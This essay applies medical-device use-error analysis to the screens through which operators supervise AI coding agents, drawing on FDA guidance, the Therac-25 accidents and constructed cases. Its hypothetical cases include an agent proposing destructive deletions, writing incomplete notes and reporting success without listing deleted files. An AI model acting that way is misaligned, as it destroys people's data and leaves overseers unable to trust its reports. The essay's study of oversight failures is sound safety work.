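# Use errors in interfaces for supervising AI agents

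## Use errors and the screens through which people supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating a web browser. Agents make errors, so many products that run them keep a person, the operator, in charge. The operator supervises through a few screens: a dialog that asks permission for the next action, a display of the code the agent has changed, and a record of what it has done. In human factors engineering, the study of how the design of equipment shapes what people do with it, a use error occurs when someone uses such a screen and gets a result that nobody wanted. Makers of medical devices search for use errors before they release a product, and the same approach suits the screens used to supervise agents.

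In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder before a colleague sees it. The agent reads some files, then displays a box asking to run the command `git clean -fd`, with a note that this will remove leftover files. The researcher has answered about thirty such boxes that afternoon and clicks yes. The command deletes files that Git, a program that stores past versions of a project, is not tracking. These include a folder of interview transcripts that the researcher had never added to Git, so Git has no copy to restore. *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, lists the command among those that an automatic reviewer blocks by default, on the presumption that they would discard uncommitted work.

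The box did not mention the transcripts, and it looked like the thirty harmless boxes before it. An analyst could also fairly say that the operator was careless or that the agent should never have proposed the command, but neither criticism helps the person who designs the box.

### Why specialists write "use error"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as a user's action, or failure to act, that the manufacturer did not expect and that leads to a result different from the one the user expected. The result must also have caused harm or had the potential to, and device failure must not be its only cause.

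The lost transcripts meet these conditions, if one counts lost work as harm. The designers of the box expected the operator to read the command and refuse it, and the operator expected a tidier folder. The agent's bad proposal contributed, but the agent deleted nothing until the operator clicked yes. The guidance allows for mixed hazards like this, which arise from both device failure and use. Most harm from a supervised agent will probably be mixed, since an operator can approve a harmful action only if the agent proposes one.

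The FDA treats "abnormal use" as a separate category, meaning deliberate violation, recklessness or sabotage that no reasonable interface design could prevent. Its list of use-related hazards, however, includes inappropriate habits that the manufacturer anticipated and could have designed against. Clicking yes without reading looks reckless, but it fits this description when a dialog appears dozens of times in an afternoon, because the manufacturer can anticipate that people will stop reading it.

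The term "use error" means only that the use went wrong. It leaves open whether the cause lies in the person, the screen, the surroundings or some mixture, whereas "user error" presumes that the person was the cause. Newman (2019), a usability engineering manager, writes that a device maker must treat a use error as a defect, like a failed component or a software fault, which means that somebody has to investigate it. The psychologist James Reason writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, that the situation matters at least as much as the person's psychology in triggering an error and shaping its form.

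The international standard on device usability, IEC 62366, has a wider definition that drops the condition about harm. It defines a use error as any act or omission by a user that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. This definition is more useful for agents, because the same click would have exposed the same design fault even if the folder had held nothing of value.

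### What the operator sees

An approval prompt is a dialog in which the agent pauses and asks the operator to allow or deny an action. In Claude Code's most cautious setting, it appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt shows the action, typically the text of a command, often with a line of explanation. It usually doesn't show which files in the current folder the command will touch, whether the action can be undone, or how it fits with the rest of the agent's work.

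Under some conditions, Claude Code's prompts for shell commands include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode." This single selection approves the command on the screen and turns off most of the prompts that would have followed.

A diff view shows the lines that the agent has added, removed or changed in a file, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. *Code modes and extras*, a course page for new users of Claude Code, recommends starting in the setting where the operator sees a diff and accepts or rejects each change. The operator has to judge whether the change is correct, which is harder than judging whether an action is permissible because it requires understanding the code. The view leaves out the rest of the program, what the code does when it runs, and any change the agent should have made but didn't. It also covers only the files that the version-control program tracks,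 so an ordinary Git diff would not show the deletion of the transcripts.

An agent log, also called a trace, records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, the output that came back, and the messages it wrote. Operators read it during a long run or afterwards. A log can include nearly everything the agent did and still omit what it failed to do, or effects that no command reported. Operators reading a log have no specific question to answer, so they must work out whether the run went well and, if not, where it went wrong and what to stop or repair. In the invented case, the log would contain one line naming the transcripts folder, because Git prints the name of each item it removes, but that line would be written after the folder was gone.

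How often the operator sees a prompt depends on the permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Anthropic documents six permission modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and create, move, copy or delete them inside the working folder |
| Plan | Read files and propose a plan; where auto mode is available, also run commands that an automatic reviewer approves |
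| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by the automatic reviewer |
| Don't ask | Only what the operator has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, apart from a short list of exceptions |

The automatic reviewer is a second AI model that examines the agent's actions in place of the operator. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode unless a setting overrides it, while sessions on Enterprise plans start in Manual. Many operators therefore see far fewer approval prompts than they would in Manual, and rely more on the log and the diff view to supervise the agent.

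### Slips, lapses, mistakes and mode errors

Much of the vocabulary for error comes from *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981). Donald Norman, a psychologist, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. A slip is easy to make in Claude Code, where operators press Shift+Tab to step through the modes in a fixed order. For someone who has enabled both of the most permissive modes, "bypass permissions" comes just before "auto". A person who wants auto but stops one press short switches off the reviewer as well as the prompts.

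The capture error, one of Norman's subtypes, matters a good deal for approval prompts. In a capture error, a familiar routine takes over from a less familiar one that resembles it. Norman's example is a driver who means to stop at the fish store but follows the usual route and arrives home without fish. Similarly, an operator who has pressed the same key to approve thirty harmless commands can press it again for a deletion, even after deciding to be careful with deletions.

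Lapses are failures of memory. Norman counted forgotten intentions and skipped steps as slips, and Reason later classed them separately. For example, an operator might switch to auto mode for one tedious task, intend to switch back, and forget. Lapses are hard to catch because, as Norman observed, when someone forgets both the intention and the action, there is little left to reveal the error.

In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the goal or belief behind it is wrong. Norman left mistakes out of his classification because they belong to decision-making rather than to carrying out an act. If the researcher read the command and believed that it would remove only clutter, the click was a mistake. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) explains that mistakes last longer than slips because the action matches the intention, so people discover the problem only when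 its effects reach them. The researcher might not discover it until days later, when they open the project to look for a transcript.

The remedy depends on the kind of error. A second box asking "Are you sure?" gives someone who pressed the wrong key a chance to notice, but it does little for someone who holds a false belief about the command, because they are already sure. A list of the files about to be deleted would help with the false belief. A designer cannot tell from the record of a click which kind of error occurred, and Norman cautions that most slips have several causes at once, so an investigator has to ask the operator what they thought they were approving.

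Mode errors are hard to classify as either slips or mistakes. The person chooses an action that would be right in one state of the system and carries it out properly, but the system is in another state. Norman took the name from text editors that had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, someone who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of recovering it.

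Permission modes allow the same kind of error. An operator may think "accept edits" covers only changes to the contents of files, and expect a prompt before any file is deleted. *Code modes and extras* describes the mode as one that accepts file edits and still asks before running other terminal commands, which could easily give a newcomer that impression. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, runs without a prompt in this mode if the files are inside the working folder.

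Labels can mislead too. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.202, the web and mobile apps could display the wrong mode for a remotely controlled session. Only the label was wrong, since prompts still followed the session's real mode, but a person working from a phone has little else to show which mode the session is in. By design, a session still does not report to the app when someone switches it into "bypass permissions" from the terminal. Changes to defaults can also mislead people, though less obviously. For subscribers whose sessions now start in auto mode, the first session after the relevant upgrade could still start in Manual. A terminal shows the notice about auto mode only once, at the top of the first session that starts in that mode because of the new default.

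### Supervising a system that usually works

The remaining categories concern how attention and judgment change over hours of supervision. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. After thirty dialog boxes that led to nothing bad, the operator notices that another has appeared but hardly takes in its contents. With approval prompts, this is called approval fatigue, and Anthropic recommends auto mode for "reducing prompt fatigue".

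Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes how people anchor on the recommendation and then look for information with that answer already in mind, so the system's errors compound their own. The format and framing of the recommendation change the size of the effect. In the invented case, the agent's note about "leftover files" is such an anchor, and an operator who reads the note first will tend to read the command as confirming it.

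The broadest problem is that people lose track of what the automated system is doing. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial process control by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor a system well when it has worked acceptably for a long time.

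Checking the system's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear which decision to accept when the two disagree.

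The half-hour limit applies less directly to AI agents than Bainbridge's remarks on working knowledge do. The limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent's operator may answer a prompt every few minutes, although harmful prompts may be as rare as events on those displays. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who had to act at once, without that preparation, acted on minimal information. Someone who returns from another window to find an agent's prompt waiting is in much the same position. Bainbridge also warned that plants made operators keep logs to force them to pay attention, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Agents write their own logs, so their operators don't even have to write the entries.

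Mica Endsley is an engineer who studies situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. Endsley has generalized the problem into a claim called the automation conundrum, which is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Endsley cites evidence largely from aviation and driving. One study counted 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and their measured awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported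 becoming more complacent.

Endsley extends these findings to AI by argument, not by experiments on people who supervise agents. Parts of the 2023 paper are also out of date, particularly its low estimate of what AI can do, but this does not weaken the conundrum, which predicts more trouble as systems improve. Asking operators whether they feel in control of an agent is a poor way to find out whether they are.

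In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker question the premise behind cataloging human failings. They object that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, when few of its own solutions would work without it. The objection is partly valid for approval prompts. A product asks a person for permission because that person may notice something the designers did not foresee, and a screen that limits the operator to a fixed routine loses that advantage. Bainbridge had identified the same problem in plants that trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence. The error categories are still useful for finding faults in a screen, provided nobody assumes that the most predictable operator is the best one.

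### Unsafe approvals and wrongful denials

An operator at an approval prompt can make two kinds of error. An unsafe approval allows an action that is harmful or forbidden, and a wrongful denial blocks a harmless action that the task needed. Both are use errors in the wider sense. Denials can do damage even though they look safe, for example when the operator refuses a security update or a backup, and a long run of refusals leaves the agent unable to finish its work.

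Designers have to count both the harmful requests that operators approve and the harmless ones they deny. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. An operator who approves everything answers 99% of the prompts correctly but stops none of the harm, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision. The unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that operators approve, is 100% for this operator. An operator who denies everything lowers that rate to zero but still supervises badly, because this also blocks the 990 harmless requests.

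Now suppose that with one screen, operators approve 5 of the 10 harmful requests and deny 10 of the 990 harmless ones. With a redesigned screen, they approve only 2 harmful requests but deny 198 harmless ones. The unsafe approval rate has dropped from 50% to 20%. The redesign may have helped operators tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just have frightened them into denying more requests, perhaps with red text. They could have denied more requests with the old screen too. If unsafe approvals had fallen to 2 while wrongful denials stayed at 10, the better explanation would be that operators had become better at telling the requests apart. Designers may give the two kinds of error different weights, since losing a database is worse than a minute's delay, but they need to count both first.

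Wrongful denials and needless prompts also affect safety indirectly. Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights would confuse operators more than help them. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. An operator of a coding agent who is worn down by interruptions can escape them, as a plant operator may not have been able to, by switching the permission mode to "bypass permissions", where almost nothing produces a prompt. A harmful command that runs in that mode isn't counted in the unsafe approval rate, because nobody was asked to approve it.

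## How medical-device makers find use errors before release

A company that makes infusion pumps or blood glucose meters tries to find likely use errors while it can still change the product. Its staff analyze where people could make mistakes, watch people try prototypes, and revise the design. They then test the finished device with the kinds of people who will use it. Two documents set out this procedure. The FDA's human factors guidance gives recommendations to companies that sell devices in the United States. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) is the amended text of the international standard IEC 62366-1, and any company that claims to comply with the standard must meet its requirements.

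The procedure has changed little in ten years. The FDA now lists a version of its guidance dated August 2026 as final. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), this was the first revision since 2016, and it aligned the definitions with international standards without changing the core expectations. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, also advises companies that programs based on the 2016 text should need few substantive changes. A separate FDA guidance, issued in May 2026, covers the documents companies submit for review. Fiala and Maiorana (2026) told manufacturers in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* that this separate guidance does not change how they should develop or test a device.

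### Finding the critical tasks

Device makers begin by describing who will use the device, what for, and where. The FDA wants them to consider traits such as users' eyesight, dexterity, literacy, emotional state and experience with similar products. People who would handle the device differently, such as nurses and patients treating themselves at home, count as separate user populations. The description should also cover noise, poor light and interruptions. The 2020 amendment to the standard, which CENELEC's *Medical devices* (2020) adopts for Europe, adds social conditions such as stress and the length of a shift.

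The company then looks for problems people have had with similar devices. It can search complaint files, recall notices, journal articles and the FDA's database of problem reports, and ask the staff who sell the device or train its users.

A task analysis breaks the use of a device into steps. In the FDA's example, using a handheld blood glucose meter takes seven steps: insert a test strip, lance a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the value, interpret it, and decide what to do. For each step, the analysts ask what someone might do wrong, what circumstances would lead to the error, what harm could follow, and how to prevent the error or limit the harm.

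Device makers also ask where in the step the user would fail. The user has to notice the information (perception), make sense of it (cognition) and respond (action). One glucose meter user might misread a digit on a dim display. Another might read the number correctly but take a dangerously high value for a normal one, and a third might understand the value but inject the wrong amount of insulin. The outcome could be the same each time, but a brighter display would help only the person who misread the digit.

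In a failure mode and effects analysis, analysts start from each step in using the device and ask what could go wrong and what harm would result. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard and work back to the events that could cause it. For both, the FDA recommends teams that include people who have used the device, such as patients or clinicians. It also warns that use errors often surprise analysts, so analysis can't replace watching people use the device.

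The results go into a use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for every user task. The left side below lists the columns in the template that Fiala and Maiorana presented. The right side adapts one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, in which American users typed a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepted only kilograms.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Enter the patient's weight |
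| Possible use error | User types the weight in pounds |
| Hazardous situation | Device works from more than twice the true weight |
| Potential harm | Misdiagnosis, leading to injury or death |
| Severity of harm | Serious |
| Critical task? | Yes |
| Risk control measure | Make the unit of weight more noticeable |
| Method of checking the measure | Test with representative users |

A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. The definition doesn't include how likely the error is, although ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risks, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. The FDA leaves out probability because it is very hard to determine for use errors, many of which are discovered only when people try the device, while severity is easier to judge in advance.

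Suppose an analyst guesses that one user in 100,000 will connect a tube to the wrong port, with fatal results, when the true figure is one in 50. If that guess could take the task off the list for testing, nobody would discover that it was wrong. Selecting tasks by severity keeps this one on the list, but testing takes longer because the list also includes some tasks that people rarely get wrong.

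### Why design changes rank above warnings

Once the team knows which errors could do serious harm, it looks for ways to control them. According to CENELEC's text of the amendment, the standard gives first priority to safe design, then to protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and then to safety information and training.

The FDA gives examples at each level. A designer can shape a connector so that it fits only the right component, or remove a feature that people select by mistake. If that isn't practical, the device can have a guard, an interlock that blocks a dangerous sequence, or an alert. User training and warnings in the manual come last because, unlike the connector, they work only if users remember the training or have read the manual.

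Warning screens belong to the middle level in the FDA's scheme. An approval prompt for an AI agent would fit there too, because it adds protection to a system that can still do harm. A designer who followed the ranking would consider whether the agent needs the power to delete files permanently before considering how to word the prompt.

The ranking also affects how the FDA reviews test results. If participants make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes a clearer manual or more training, it must supply data showing that the change reduces the risk to an acceptable level. It also cannot promise to fix a correctable and potentially harmful design flaw in a later version, as software companies routinely do.

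One of the FDA's hypothetical cases closely resembles approval fatigue. A device has given many false alarms, so a user ignores its warning that it is overheating. The suggested measures are fewer false alarms, more emphasis in the manual and more training. Reducing the false alarms should come first under the FDA's ranking.

### Testing during design and at the end

Formative evaluation takes place while the design can still change. The IEC defines its purpose as exploring an interface's strengths and weaknesses and discovering unanticipated use errors. Researchers may work informally, using mock-ups, asking people to think aloud, or stopping to discuss a difficulty. The company's own employees may take part, although they can mislead the researchers because they know the device too well or hesitate to criticize it. The team keeps revising and retesting the design until the device is ready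 for the final test.

Summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, tests whether people can use the finished interface safely. The FDA sets stricter conditions for it. Participants must represent the real users, the interface must represent the final design, and the test must include every critical task under realistic conditions. If real users face distractions or several alarms at once, participants should too. Company employees can take part only in rare cases. Researchers must define success on each task before the test begins.

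Participants must not think aloud in the final test, because people don't normally narrate what they are doing. The moderator must not steer them. Their training has to match what real users would get, with a gap before the test so that they can forget some of it. If most users would get no training, the participants get none. Researchers record errors and close calls, in which someone makes an error or runs into difficulty but recovers before any harm occurs. They use questions to test critical knowledge that doesn't show in behavior, such as knowing never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room.

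After the tasks, researchers interview each participant about every error or difficulty they observed, using open and neutral questions such as "How did that happen?" They need these interviews because the same action can have different causes, as the earlier distinction between slips and mistakes suggests. Participants sometimes give a different reason than the observer assumed, and some never noticed the error. Participants who performed perfectly may still mention a confusing screen that could easily have led them to make an error.

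The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical study of an infusion device. Three participants start to purge the tubing, which flushes fluid through it, while it is still connected to the patient. Observers can't tell why, but in interviews the three explain that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error say the same. The company redesigns the screen and tests again, and nobody repeats the error. If the researchers had only counted errors, they would not have known what to change.

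Some errors remain even after the manufacturer has made every practical improvement. It then has to show that it cannot reasonably reduce the remaining risk and that the device's benefits outweigh that risk. In another of the FDA's examples, several people testing a glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept this risk because further changes to the interface would be unlikely to reduce it and the meter's benefits outweigh it.

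A company could abuse this reasoning by declaring any persistent habit impossible to fix through design. An AI company might say this about operators' habit of approving prompts without reading them. Under the FDA's approach, the company would first have to show that fewer prompts, clearer prompts or a less powerful agent would not reduce the error, or would not be practical.

### What fifteen participants can reveal

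The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population, and sometimes more. Whether this is enough depends on how common the error is. Suppose a fraction *p* of users would make a particular error during the test. The chance that one randomly chosen participant avoids it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent participants all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

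1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of users would make an error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If 5% of users would make it, the chance falls to 54%.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 5 participants | With 15 | With 30 | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | More than 99% | 14 |
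| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 299 |

Even if 18% of users would make an error, there is about a 5% chance that all 15 participants in a test would avoid it. A company that sees no errors among 15 participants therefore can't conclude that fewer than one user in 100 would make one.

The FDA supports its minimum with a study by Faulkner (2003), who gave 60 people a software task and then drew 100 random samples of various sizes from the results. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%. These figures are consistent with the formula because they measure the share of all known problems found in one piece of software. A sample can find most problems and still miss a rare one, which in a safety test may be fatal.

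The formula also assumes that the participants represent the device's users. If 10% of beginners would make an error and no experienced users would, a test with 15 experienced users won't reveal it. This is one reason to test each user population separately. The FDA cautions that people differ widely in how likely they are to encounter a given problem, and that nobody can calculate a statistically correct sample size in advance.

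A small sample suits the FDA's purpose, which is to find and understand errors rather than estimate how often they occur. A single serious error is reason enough to investigate. But 15 people answering one harmful prompt each would not provide enough data for a company to determine whether a new screen lowers the unsafe approval rate from 10% to 5%.

### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Faulty software caused overdoses, and the interface then led operators to repeat some of them.

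The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because the beam first had to strike a target that converted it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied much more on software in the Therac-25.

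In March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the slip and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. The screen showed the corrected prescription and a message that the beam was ready, but the machine fired at the strength meant for X-rays. A different software fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. A counter periodically rolled over to zero, and when it did, the software skipped a check on the turntable's position.

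The operators could not see either fault. The first overdose at Tyler followed a correct edit and a normal command to start treatment, so it was a device failure, not a use error.

The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the code, and a sheet attached to the machine listed it as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later said this meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the display showed only 6 of the 202 requested units delivered, as if the patient had received almost nothing.

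The machine could stop in a "treatment suspend", which required a full reset, or a "treatment pause", which let the operator resume by pressing P (for "proceed") up to five times before a reset was required. Malfunction 54 caused only a pause. The video link and intercom to the treatment room were not working that day. The operator pressed P, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose as he was trying to get off the table. He died five months later.

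Operators normally responded to a stop by pressing P. The machine stopped often, and they had come to see the stops as a nuisance with no consequences for patients. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator who saw "no dose" on the display pressed P four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

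A task analysis would trace most of the trouble to cognition. The operators noticed the messages but didn't understand the codes, and the dose display pointed to the wrong conclusion. They could then resume treatment with a single key, which made it the easiest thing to do. The second overdose at Tyler was a mixed hazard because it required both the faulty software and the operator's decision to continue.

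A good usability test would probably have caught the interface problem. The severity of the possible harm is enough to make responding to a malfunction a critical task, and if most operators press P, 15 participants are more than enough to reveal the pattern. But the test would have needed many harmless stops first, because people new to the machine might have treated the first malfunction as an emergency. The editing fault would have been much harder to find this way because it appeared only when someone corrected the mode within a few seconds. It called for software analysis and independent hardware protection.

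AECL's 1983 safety analysis shows the danger of relying on estimated probabilities. AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. The estimate concerned the software, not the operators, but an unfounded estimate of operator error could just as easily lead a manufacturer to dismiss a hazard.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and to tape over its contacts, so that operators could not go back and edit a prescription. The FDA found the notice inadequate, partly because it did not explain the hazard. AECL's later corrections included a hardware shutdown that did not depend on the software, readable messages in place of the codes, and a requirement that operators re-enter the treatment settings after any interruption involving the dose measurement.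 The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault in its software, but its hardware protection stopped the beam, and users noticed only blown fuses.

### What carries over to AI agents

An operator at an approval prompt is in a similar position to the Therac-25 operators. Most interruptions are harmless, the text can be hard to interpret, and one key lets the work continue. But the approval prompt appears before the action, so the operator can still prevent all of the harm, whereas the Therac-25's malfunction message came after the first overdose.

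Most of the device makers' procedure therefore applies to agent interfaces. A company can describe its operators and their working conditions, break the use of a prompt into steps, and choose critical tasks by how much harm a wrong answer could do. It can watch people use early versions and ask them what they thought they were approving. It can also change what the agent can do before it rewrites the warnings. The Therac-25 case suggests that test participants should answer many harmless prompts before a harmful one appears, and the FDA already recommends repeating critical tasks when typical use involves repetition.

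The range of possible actions is a harder problem. Using a glucose meter takes seven steps, and analysts can list nearly everything a user might do at each. The operator of a coding agent also repeats a short sequence (notice the prompt, read it, understand it, answer), but the command in the prompt could be almost anything. Answering a prompt is a critical task if the command could cause serious harm, so many prompts will count as critical when analysts select tasks by severity. Analysts can group actions by their possible effects, such as deleting data, sending it outside the company or spending money, and test examples from each group. These tests give little assurance about kinds of action that nobody thought to include.

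An agent also writes part of the interface used to supervise it. A device manufacturer fixes the wording of its warnings before the final, or summative, test, but an agent may write a new note to accompany each command, and that note can be wrong or omit the most important fact. A summative test would have to include misleading notes as well as accurate ones.

Frequent updates are another problem, because a summative test applies to a final design and an agent product may change every few weeks. The FDA, however, lets a manufacturer test only the parts of a modified device that the change affects. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labeling, it need not submit new human factors test data.

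An AI company might reason the same way when it puts a new model behind an unchanged approval prompt. The argument is weak if the model writes the explanations operators read, because a new model will change them. The new model may also propose different actions and make harmful requests less often, which could leave operators less alert when one appears. Fiala and Maiorana acknowledge that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface, and the FDA has not tried to define the term. A new model should count as a change to an agent's interface until a test with operators shows otherwise.

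## One approval prompt analysed step by step

In this constructed example, a developer looks after a small company's website. The server is almost out of disk space, so the nightly build, which turns the site's source code into a working version, keeps failing. The developer asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and turns to other work. A few minutes later the agent stops and displays this prompt:

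```
Run this command?

    bash scripts/cleanup.sh

Clears old build files to free disk space

  1. Yes
  2. Yes, and don't ask again for this command
  3. No
```

The command runs a script, which is a file of further commands. A former colleague wrote this one two years ago to empty the `build`, `cache` and `uploads` folders. At the time, `uploads` held test images. It now holds 4,000 documents from customers that the live website uses. Git does not track the folder. A backup program copies it every night and overwrites the previous copy, and sixty documents have arrived since the last copy.

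The agent's note is true but incomplete, and nobody has tampered with anything. The developer should answer no, or ask for a command that leaves `uploads` alone. A device maker would ask what the developer has to do to reach that answer, and what could go wrong in the process.

### Oversight before and after the prompt

The developer had chances to prevent the deletion before the prompt appeared, and a later check could still limit the damage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents, and describes four forms of oversight work: limits set beforehand, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

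Developers set limits by configuring the agent and writing instructions for it before they hand over a task. One interviewee kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. In the example, the developer could have protected `uploads` in advance with a restriction on the folder itself, which would have stopped the script. A filter that looked for the word "uploads" in commands would have let this one through. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that command filters are unreliable because they check the text of a command, not its effect.

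In joint planning, the developer and the agent settle the goal and the approach before the agent acts. The interviewees drafted plans with their agents and split large jobs into small ones. They also found it hard to judge how much to spell out, since a fact obvious to a developer may be missing from the agent's instructions. The developer in the example knows that `uploads` is in use but didn't mention it. If the agent had first listed the folders it meant to empty, the developer could have objected then.

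Monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The approval prompt belongs to this stage, and it may interrupt someone who has not been watching. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely monitored their agents, perhaps because they mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly. Two surveys suggest that monitoring is more common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 107 software practitioners interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a run. Agents may need more watching now that they take on longer tasks, but people may also overstate how closely they watch.

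The interviewees spoke most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They saved time by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick skim would reveal any problems. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. A reviewer who took these shortcuts could easily miss the lost documents. The plan was to clear old build files, the tests might never open a customer's document, and the loss, like that of the transcripts, would not appear in a Git diff.

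Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect their questions. This would seriously weaken an estimate of how developers behave, but it matters less for a task analysis, which only requires a list of the points at which someone could prevent or catch an error.

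### Eight steps and their possible failures

Answering the prompt and checking what happened takes eight steps. The table below is a use-related risk analysis of these steps. Each row gives one plausible failure, though most steps could fail in other ways.

| Step | Possible failure | Cause in the interface | Harm | Design measure | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the prompt | Perception: misses it while working in another window | Prompt appears only in the agent's window | Agent waits and the build stays broken | Send a notification outside that window | No |
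| 2. Recall the task | Cognition: remembers a clean-up, but not that it covered only build files | Original request has scrolled out of view | Developer judges the command by the agent's note | Repeat the developer's own request in the prompt | No |
| 3. Read the command | Perception: reads the note and skips the command | Note is easier to read, and the prompt looks like earlier harmless ones | Nobody opens the script, which deletes the documents | Flag commands that run a script and show its contents | Yes |
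| 4. Work out its effect | Cognition: believes the script deletes only build files | Prompt names the script but not the folders | Script deletes the documents | List the folders and the number of files in each | Yes |
| 5. Compare the effect with the request | Cognition: sees `uploads` in the script but assumes it still holds test images | Prompt doesn't distinguish requested deletions from others | Script deletes the documents | List deletions outside the request separately, with the date of the newest file | Yes |
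| 6. Judge reversibility | Cognition: assumes Git or the backup could restore everything | Prompt gives no information about recovery | Company permanently loses at least the 60 newest documents | Show what is recoverable, or hold deleted files until the developer confirms | Yes |
| 7. Choose an answer | Action: presses 1 from habit, or 2 by mistake | One key approves, and the two "yes" answers are adjacent | Script deletes the documents; after answer 2 it can run again without a prompt | Move "don't ask again" to a separate screen and let the developer approve part of the action | Yes |
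| 8. Confirm the result | Perception: doesn't notice that the documents have gone | Agent reports success without listing the deleted files | Next backup overwrites the good copy, and all 4,000 documents are lost | List the deleted files at once and offer to restore them | Yes |

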